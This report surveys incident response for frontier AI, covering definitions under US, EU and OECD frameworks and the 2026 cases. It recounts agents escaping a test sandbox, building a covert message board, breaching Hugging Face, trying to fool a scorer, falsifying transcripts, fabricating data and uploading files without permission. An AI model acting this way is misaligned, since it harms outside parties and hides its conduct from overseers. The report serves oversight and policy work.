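# Incident response for frontier AI: defining, classifying and handling incidents under a shared framework

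## What incident response means for frontier AI

Incident response means preparing for, detecting, containing, recovering from and learning from events in which a system causes harm or endangers the people who rely on it. Computer security teams have done this for decades, mostly against intruders. Frontier AI incident response applies this work to the most capable general-purpose AI models. Someone may attack such a model or use it to hurt others, or the model may do damage that nobody asked for. Companies, US states, federal agencies and the European Union have each written some rules for these cases, but as of December 2026 no single framework covers all developers.

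### Developers, models and agents

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. Six of them (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, in May 2026. Other companies often handle a model before it reaches the public. OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes developers from inference providers, which host and run models, and from deployers, which serve models or applications to end users. One company can fill all of these roles, but when several companies share them, the logs and the controls for shutting a model down are split among those companies.

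During training, a developer runs enormous amounts of text and practice tasks through a model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the output scores well. Nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. During evaluation, testers set the model tasks to find out what it can do and whether its safeguards hold. They sometimes lower the safeguards on purpose, as OpenAI did in the cybersecurity tests during which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Deployment is the model's release for use, by the public or only by the developer's own staff. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), a statement by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes risks "now emerging earlier, during AI development itself", whereas risk used to seem to begin at deployment.

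An agent is a model connected to tools that let it take actions as well as produce text. The connecting software, called scaffolding, lets the model browse the web, run code or send messages, and may coordinate several sub-agents at once. A person usually has to act on a chatbot's wrong answer before anything happens, but an agent's error can itself be a sent email or a deleted database. Agents are already widespread. By early 2026, developers had released hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the agents that people downloaded could work in unconstrained environments, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026).

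### Sharing, reporting and responding

People who discuss AI incidents often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguishes them in four ways.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
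| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight by authorities | Containment and repair |
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many-way | One-way, typically from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

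Suppose a developer discovers that its agent has used a leaked password to enter a supplier's server. Response means cutting the agent off, changing the password and helping the supplier clean up. Reporting means filing a notice with whichever authority is legally designated. Sharing means telling competitors which flaw in the test set-up let the agent out, so that they can check their own set-ups.

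The Forum uses "response" narrowly, for what happens after someone has identified an incident. Security teams usually mean more by it, including the preparation beforehand and the lessons afterwards, and in that wider sense reporting is one part of response. The US guidance of October 2026 covers the wider span. It is the work of three agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) has five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. ("Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for advanced AI.)

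The Forum insists on the distinction for practical reasons. If taking part in an information-sharing forum can trigger a legal duty to report, companies will share less. Deadlines that require companies to report a root cause before they know it will produce premature and unreliable reports. And a duty to report does not by itself give companies or governments any capacity to respond.

These warnings come from a body whose members would have to file the reports, and some of its advice suits them. For example, it would leave most near misses to voluntary sharing, whereas GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends making them reportable by law. Yet GovAI's evidence supports the basic distinction, because it shows that an incident can be reported without other developers learning from it. OpenAI notified EU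 authorities of the Hugging Face breach, but the EU rules required neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

### How a model failure differs from a software failure

To understand an ordinary software fault, an engineer tries to reproduce it by giving the program the same input in the same state. This often fails with a model, because language models usually generate text with some randomness and an agent's actions also depend on what each website or tool returned at the time. NIST, NSA and CISA name agents' "nondeterministic nature" as one reason established security practice needs additions. In an abstract for a NIST workshop held in May 2026, printed in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity argued that forensic work on agents fails unless the operator has captured a "reproducibility envelope"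 before the incident. In practice, that would mean a record of the model version, its instructions and settings, and everything its tools returned.

The cause may also lie outside the code. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), the opening slides for the same workshop, lists reward hacking among the malfunctions that responders should expect. In reward hacking, a model finds a shortcut that scores well but defeats the purpose of the task. The slides also list sycophancy, in which a model flatters users to the point of encouraging delusions or self-harm. Training can cause either behaviour even when the surrounding software works as written, in which case there is no faulty code to patch. A lasting repair may require retraining, and until then the developer can only restrict what the model does or who can use it. Machine learning engineers understand the training, but Robert Saul,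 who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, warned in his abstract that they may never have taken part in an incident response. The October guidance also describes agents exploiting misconfigurations that a person introduced, so an investigator has to consider both training and configuration.

Scale also complicates incident response, because thousands of businesses may build on one model and a flaw in it affects all their products at once. A developer that hosts the model can correct every copy in one step, which few manufacturers can do, but the same step can break whatever depends on the old behaviour. Saul described responders having to choose between stopping an agent in the middle of its work, rolling the model back to an earlier version and isolating a knowledge base that other systems still use. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns of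 effects that cascade across organisations and sectors. Once a developer publishes the weights, it loses central control, because anyone can keep and run a copy. Matias and Zhang point to a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads.

The largest difference from a cybersecurity incident is that the AI system can be the actor. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case from 2026 in which Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. No intruder took part, and the department said its systems were never compromised. NIST, NSA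 and CISA distinguish a control incident, whose source is an AI system, from a cybersecurity incident, whose target is information or a computer system. An event can be both, as when an agent breaks into somebody's server without instruction. The difference changes the responder's first step. There may be no outsider to lock out, because the actor is the operator's own product, using access the operator gave it. Lambros concluded that containment has to act more on what an agent has authority to do than on which part of the network it occupies.

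People disagree about how much of this is new. Saul's abstract says that responding to AI incidents "is not a new discipline", only the usual planning cycle with new assets, new colleagues and new ways to fail. Lambros rejected both that view and the opposite view that responders should start over. He held that the ordinary cycle survives, but that each phase has one weakness that agents make worse. *AI Security Priorities* goes further and places model theft, manipulated inputs and misalignment largely outside existing frameworks. That seems too strong for model theft, which Raunak and Cihon classify under a working definition any security team would recognise, a threat to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system. Saul was speaking in a session on attacks against AI, and the old assumptions mostly hold when there is an adversary, but much less well for an agent that nobody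 attacked. The October guidance takes roughly a middle course, tying its practices to NIST's existing cybersecurity framework and adding to them where agents require it.

### Who has written rules so far

Companies have their own procedures. NVIDIA's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), provides for safety drills and for rolling a misused model back to an earlier version. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a framework for reporting misalignment (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). In the US, California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report what it calls critical safety incidents, and New York has adopted its own rules. The federal agencies' October guidance is voluntary. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The OECD,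 an intergovernmental body for economic policy, has published definitions of AI incidents and hazards that governments may choose to adopt.

When the White House presented an executive order and an industry accord in September 2026, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). But within weeks the White House's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put an official in charge of designing the process.

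### How the idea grew

The earliest efforts recorded incidents but left the response to others. The AI Incident Database began in 2018 as a spreadsheet. According to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), its founder called the entries "incidents" because "accidents" and "failures" excluded intentional harm, "vulnerabilities" and "hazards" were not events, and "crashes" and "recalls" were too specific. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review it. The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026. Such collections show what goes wrong in public, but they depend heavily on second-hand accounts, a weakness that Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University described at the NIST workshop. The technical details usually stay with the company.

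In 2023 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a framework for how developers should respond when a deployed model proves dangerous. It has four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. It also includes graduated restrictions, from blocking individual users to withdrawing the model from the market. An article in Tech Policy Press (2024) compared the framework with the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and found that none had a clear, detailed plan for such cases. Starting with deployed models was reasonable in 2023, but the framework leaves out agents that break their limits during a test.

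Guidance for a wider audience followed. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, says its guidebook for connecting security response and AI response dates from 2024. The Coalition for Secure AI published a response framework in autumn 2025. A year later, Hengesbaugh (2026) wrote in *Preparing for AI incidents* that few organisations had updated their playbooks for AI.

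AI incident response became US federal policy with the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration released on 23 July 2025. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* counts more than 90 policy goals in the plan. The plan's section "Promote Mature Federal Capacity for AI Incident Response" starts from the possibility that AI systems will fail and disrupt critical services or infrastructure. It calls on the government to promote AI response actions within existing incident response doctrine in the public and private sectors, which assumes that this doctrine can accommodate AI. NIST is to lead work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in response teams' standards, response frameworks, best practices and technical capabilities, including "fly-away kits", the portable equipment that responders carry to a site.

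NIST treated that assumption as an open question at its Workshop on AI Incident Management on 14 May 2026. Its announcement described a new class of incidents in which AI systems are both targets and sources of risk. The agenda included a session on each role and a panel on who is responsible for what when agents act. Raunak and Cihon proposed two categories. In "AI under attack", an adversary compromises the system, for instance by poisoning its training data or stealing the model. "Misuse or malfunction" covers harm from the use or failure of AI without such a compromise. NIST planned one workstream to update cybersecurity response practice for attacks and another to develop new recommendations for misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety.

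An agent that leaves its test environment fits poorly into that scheme. The nearest category is malfunction, but the working definition required harm to have occurred, and the listed examples did not include an agent breaking its operator's limits. By October, after the Hugging Face breach and similar disclosures, the federal guidance had a separate definition for this kind of event. It applies even if no one outside the developer is affected.

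### The questions a shared framework must settle

The incidents of 2026 supply the test cases. A framework that developers, governments and affected parties could all use would have to answer these questions, roughly in the order in which a responder meets them:

1. What counts as an incident, given that the existing laws and guidance define it differently?
2. Do near misses count, or events inside a developer's own tests, or harm that builds up gradually?
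3. How should responders sort incidents by type and rate their severity?
4. Who has the authority to act, and what observable conditions oblige staff to pass an incident upwards or outside the company?
5. How can an operator stop the harm without destroying the evidence, and what must it establish before it restarts the system?
6. Which authorities and affected parties must the developer notify, how soon and in how much detail?
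7. Who investigates the cause, and with what access to the model and its records?
8. What would lead companies to report candidly when a plaintiff or prosecutor could use the report against them, and how do the lessons reach their competitors?
9. How can anyone check that the arrangements work before a severe incident puts them to the test?

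## The incidents of 2026 and how they were handled

The best documented incident of 2026 occurred in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Both companies published accounts of it, and OpenAI let three outside researchers read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts. Accounts of the year's other cases are less detailed, and several lack basic dates. These cases still matter because the Hugging Face breach was in some ways easy to respond to. The victim was a technology company that noticed the intrusion itself, and OpenAI disclosed its part the day after linking the breach to its agents.

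### What OpenAI was testing

In early July OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each agent had to break into a piece of software and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers with no direct connection to the internet. OpenAI had switched off its anti-hacking filters to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents could still install software packages, which they fetched from Artifactory, a third-party product that OpenAI hosted on its own network. Artifactory could reach the internet, and the agents got out through it.

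Two models took part, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and never meant to release. Many of its tasks may have had no solution. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's summary accompanying the report, counts 198 tasks out of 898 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

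### The signs in May and June

Each agent was meant to work alone, without communicating with the others. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Other agents found the note and left their own, and over the following weeks they came to use the server as a shared message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to access the internet, which was forbidden. At about that time, an internal OpenAI team saw an agent using the board and noticed the internet access.

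A month later, agents in an ExploitGym run obtained administrator rights over the server. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. The activity continued for another week, until its volume took the server down late on 4 July.

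This time responders found an administrator-level compromise. On 5 July they took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on 6 July and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered. According to its own chronology, responders described the board on 27 June. Both statements can be true if the on-call staff saw the problem but the organisation failed to pass their knowledge on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios is blunter, writing in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the company "missed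 and failed to act on several warning signs".

### What the agents reached

On 8 July agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on it by 13 July. Between them they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. (Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside the scope of their work.)

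On 10 July an agent found 14 publicly exposed Hugging Face user credentials and posted them to the board. On Saturday 11 July agents extracted secrets from Hugging Face's production systems, then ran their own commands there. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several server clusters. By the end they had run code on 41 production servers, collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and messaging platform, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied private test data and placed some of it in public repositories on Hugging Face.

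The incident also affected outside parties other than Hugging Face. Agents took over a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. They also stored material in an account at a service that OpenAI does not name. By 28 July OpenAI had found that agents had entered four accounts on four services during the incident, two of which they only read. It had also found a few more accounts that agents had entered during other evaluations.

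OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues, who had the transcripts, concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. This correction took five weeks to reach the public. Requiring a firm account of motive in the first days would have led to the wrong one being reported.

### Who noticed, and what OpenAI stopped

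Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a combination of signals in its monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. It cut off the intruder's access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes closing the flaws that let the intruder in, rebuilding the affected machines and replacing credentials. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial frontier models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and used it to work through more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model was behind it or who was running it.

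On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer, to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, an alert about different activity led to the discovery of what had happened. Agents had turned back to OpenAI's own research network, and at 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the package server's credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In the intervening five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, and took control of the machine running the package server.

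On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stashed at the unnamed service, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package server, and the two companies realised they were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI states that the activity on its own network did not contribute to the intrusion into Hugging Face. A second intrusion therefore set off the alarm that exposed the breach. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only when Hugging Face traced the server's address.

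Containment took ten days from the alert. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled the 311 repositories that served as the message board. The same day, they stopped ExploitGym from running and at first blocked all outbound connections from the research sandboxes. By 23 July, teams reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked its weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model and any models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more saved version, which it had only then identified.

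### Whom OpenAI told, and what it published

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the incident on 20 July and the public on 21 July. In that first public notice, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol, mentioned an unreleased model and called the incident "unprecedented". It did not mention the signs from May and June, which became public in August, first in a talk at the Black Hat security conference and then in the technical report. Updates on 28 and 29 July covered the other affected accounts, whose service owners OpenAI was still notifying, and the outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike.

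The record of what governments learned is much vaguer. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, but gave no date. OpenAI also notified EU authorities. A California emergency services official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report to the state, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation.

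### The Medicare portal

In a second OpenAI case, a research model looking into the cost of public healthcare in Australia entered non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI informed Services Australia, the government agency that administers Medicare, on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, called it unacceptable and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late disclosure.

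Press accounts give different dates for the model's access to the Medicare portal. AsiaOne's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that Albanese gave the date as 18 July, while EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* reports that he said 18 June. June is much more likely, because EconoTimes describes a gap of nearly three months before the notice, and Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) puts the gap at 84 days, which matches 18 June exactly.

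The two sides also differ on what the model did. OpenAI has acknowledged that the model accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Albanese added that it wrote files to an internal server, which investigators were still examining in late September. Neither side has found evidence that it reached personal records. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised.

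Without the date on which OpenAI discovered the access, the 84 days do not show how long the company kept quiet. If staff found the access in early September, while searching old records after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI was slow to detect it but prompt to report it. If they knew in June, the company failed to give notice, which calls for a different remedy. OpenAI was not responsible for all of the delay. Another two weeks passed between the notice and Albanese's announcement, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that reveal delays in Canberra.

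Mission Local mentions another OpenAI case, from May, in which agents hijacked a German website. Reuters made the case public. OpenAI has also had to explain why it handled its models' activity on a wiki differently from the Hugging Face breach. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI said that the breach went through conventional incident response because it had damaged the security of two companies, while the wiki activity looked to it like another instance of misalignment that it had already described in its research. The company acknowledged that this distinction is getting harder to maintain. The distinction is weak from the perspective of the wiki's operator, who needs to know what happened regardless of which OpenAI team handles the case.

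### Anthropic's cases

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. As Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains, an important difference from OpenAI's case was that the models did not have to break out of their test environment. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the environments were online because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that helped run the tests. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise and got in with basic techniques. Like OpenAI, Anthropic was testing without the safeguards that it puts on public models, and it maintains that those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

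By September, Anthropic had found four incidents by searching 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. It now requires outside partners to meet set conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards. The Next Web interprets the four incidents as a single failure in the supply chain for evaluations. This is partly right, since all four go back to one partner's misconfiguration, but it does not fully explain the worst incident. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, recounts that Claude Mythos 5 discovered it had access to the real internet and then spent hours trying to create accounts and find cryptocurrency. The misconfigured network explains why the model could reach outside systems, but not why it continued after that discovery.

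The incidents Anthropic disclosed in October were different. They included the 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website and a false tip to the Philadelphia police. In both cases the problem was what a public authority received, and a security team looking for intruders would have had little reason to notice it.

### Other developers and outside testers

Google's Gemini intruded into three companies while an outside lab was testing it. In such tests, the people who can stop the agent may not work for the company that made the model. A Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test. In a milder case, Trajectory Labs' agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks.

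### The six cases of 16 September

On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misaligned behaviour together with a procedure for disclosing more. Most are much smaller than the Hugging Face breach. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe them as follows:

- An unreleased model wrote instructions to ignore its developer's messages into the summaries that it kept of its own work. OpenAI found 27 such summaries.
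- During training, GPT-5.6 Sol models concealed mistakes and invented missing historical data.
- A model searched public code repositories for exposed access keys, tried to use disposable email accounts and, when it still could not get the figures it needed, fabricated earnings data.
- On two occasions models uploaded data and a task image to public file-hosting services without asking the user.
- Models in separate training tasks exchanged requests and answers through the package server.
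- Agents working together uploaded a workbook to public hosting services, although their instructions limited them to local files.

The exchange through the package server is the same kind of activity that preceded the Hugging Face breach, so the incident total should not simply increase by six.

The dates also appear to conflict. In *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, OpenAI says it observed the behaviour "in the last six months", which would mean since mid-March 2026. Fried and Sabin date the two unrequested uploads to October and January, and that October can only be in 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's staff may have discovered old uploads during a later search, which would reconcile the two accounts, but this is a guess. The discrepancy shows why an incident report needs separate fields for when an event happened and when someone found it.

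### The dates side by side

A question mark means that there is no confirmed date. All dates are in 2026 except where the table gives another year.

| Case | Occurred | Developer detected it | Affected party told | Government told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found 20 July | 20 July (Hugging Face had already noticed) | By Hugging Face: by 16 July. By OpenAI: ? | By Hugging Face: 16 July. By OpenAI: 21 July |
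| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 18 June (18 July in one account) | ? | 10 September | 10 September (same body) | 24 September |
| OpenAI: German website | May | ? | ? | ? | ? (by Reuters) |
| OpenAI: six misalignment cases | Earliest in October 2025 | ? ("last six months") | ? | ? | 16 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | ? | ? | ? | ? | 30 July |
| Anthropic: visa applications | 2026 | ? | ? | ? | October |
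| Anthropic: false police tip | ? | ? | ? | ? | October |
| Google: three companies | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Meta: one company | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Trajectory Labs: Epoch AI | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

### What these cases cannot show

These cases include only incidents that were detected and made public, so they cannot show how often incidents occur. In July, KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that chose not to mention it. At that point, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have disclosed a containment failure. The table does not show whether they are prominent because they control their agents less well or because they search more for incidents and are more open about them. A developer with no entries may have had no incidents or may never have looked for them.

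What a company finds depends heavily on how hard it looks. Anthropic's fourth incident emerged from a search of 481 million transcripts. OpenAI measured how common unauthorised communication had been during training only after it had used lessons from the breach to improve its monitoring. The records are also not fully reliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. This falsification was small in scale and they detected it, but investigators cannot count falsification they don't detect.

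The sample is also heavily skewed towards incidents in testing, where developers keep detailed logs. OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that their production safeguards would have caught or blocked the worst behaviour. That may well be right, but these cases cannot confirm it because the safeguards were switched off. The cases provide even less evidence about models with published weights, because no developer logs what private copies do.

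## Defining an incident

The Hugging Face breach was clearly an incident under the US federal guidance of October 2026, but California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it under state law. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions because they use different criteria. The OECD, the EU and, with one exception, the US states define an incident by whether harm occurred. The October guidance defines it by whether an agent broke a control its operator had imposed. An older federal definition, written for computer security in general, depends mainly on whether someone attacked or endangered a system or the information on it.

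### Harm done: the OECD and the EU

The OECD's definition is the broadest of those based on harm. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, drew on a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. Their "AI incident" has three elements:

- There is an event, a circumstance or a series of events.
- The development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly.
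- The harm is of a listed kind: to people's health; to the running of critical infrastructure; to human rights or legally protected fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or to property, communities or the environment.

The accompanying notes widen the definition considerably. "Use" includes deliberate misuse, and "health" includes mental health. Financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation count as harm to property. An incident can also occur before the system's release, for instance if training on proprietary material infringes copyright. A response team that adopted the definition unchanged would have to handle copyright disputes as well as break-ins.

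A "serious AI incident" is defined in the same way but with a higher threshold. It requires a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious violation of rights, or serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means, and they allow for small incidents that add up to a serious one. An "AI disaster" is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. If harm is plausible but has not happened, the event is a hazard.

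Perset and Aranda aligned their definition of a serious incident with the draft EU AI Act. The final Act defines the term in Article 3(49), with a similar list of qualifying results. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, summarise these as death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. Unlike the OECD's definitions, the Act's definition carries a legal duty to report to the EU's AI Office.

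A break-in that injures nobody and destroys little does not fit well in the EU's list of serious incidents. The European Commission has issued non-binding guidance that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but a developer could still argue from the text of the Act that it did not have to report the break-in.

### Harm with one exception: the US states

California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". The enacted text, which a database of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has four limbs, and any one of them is enough:

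1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must take place outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

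The second and fourth limbs depend on a further definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
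- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Some of the results are odd. Stealing the weights of the world's most capable model is not a critical safety incident unless somebody gets hurt as a result. A single injury is enough if the developer has lost control of the model, but an attack that injured 40 people would apparently not count if a user had misused a model that was still under control to build the weapon.

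The four parts of California's definition also appear, in the same wording, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the engrossed bill of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, known as SB 315. New York's governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed on 7 July, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois act as substantially modelled on the other two. A developer can therefore analyse an event once for all three states, but any gap in California's definition now exists in all three.

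### A control broken, or a system attacked

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA defined a control incident as significant, uninstructed actions by one or more AI agents that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The operator must have imposed these limits to define the task or to ensure human oversight. The definition does not require harm, and it applies during development, evaluation and use.

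Including implicit limits is important because few operators would think to write down that an agent must not contact the police. It can also lead to arguments afterwards about what the operator had implied. The word "significant" is similarly open to argument, and the agencies list severity scores as future work.

Under the older definition, which comes from federal statute and NIST's general guidance on incident response, an occurrence is an incident if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system. Most people would call this an attack. The second is that it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies. This condition is much wider and, read literally, covers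 any customer's breach of a service's terms of use.

A control incident can occur without a breach of computer security. The agencies' examples include an agent that moves physical machinery, contacts outsiders or makes payments without authorisation.

### When an attacker directs the agent

In the October guidance, an action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed it. Actions that result from a prompt injection therefore count as instructed, and the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The agencies treat a deliberately backdoored model, one that someone has rigged to misbehave, the same way.

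A sensible starting point is to separate cases where a criminal hijacks an agent from cases where an agent breaks its limits with no attacker involved. After a hijacking, responders need to find and close the criminal's way in, whereas in the second case they need to examine the agent's training, its instructions and the controls around it. Counting both together would also obscure how often agents break their limits unprompted.

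The definition is hard to apply when an event has more than one cause. Suppose an injected instruction tells an agent to forward a file, and the agent finds the file locked and steals an administrator's password to open it. The attacker directed the forwarding but not the theft. The phrase "primary cause" suggests that the event could still qualify because of the theft, but the definition gives no rule for weighing the two causes.

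A real case raises a similar problem. *AI-Assisted Commit Enables North Korean Malware Attack on Crypto Trading Agent* (2026), an automated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus co-wrote a code change that added a malicious software package to a trading agent. The malware let thieves reach users' funds. The entry treats this as direct harm, which makes the OECD's test easy to apply. The control test is harder to apply. If the attackers only published the package and waited for someone to install it, it is hard to say that they "directed" the model to choose it.

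Agents can also instruct one another. During the Hugging Face breach, agents posted requests on a shared message board, and other agents acted on them. If the agent making a request counted as an adversarial source, every agent that complied would count as "instructed", and a group of agents could hardly ever cause a control incident. The better reading treats the group as a single actor, which the words "one or more" in the definition support.

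The operator's own instructions may also be part of the cause. According to KQED, OpenAI had told its models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company. Anthropic's case is harder to classify because its models were, to some extent, doing what they were told. They attacked three real organisations after the company had told them that they were in a simulation. The agencies' examples include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that a person introduced, which supports counting Anthropic's case as a control incident.

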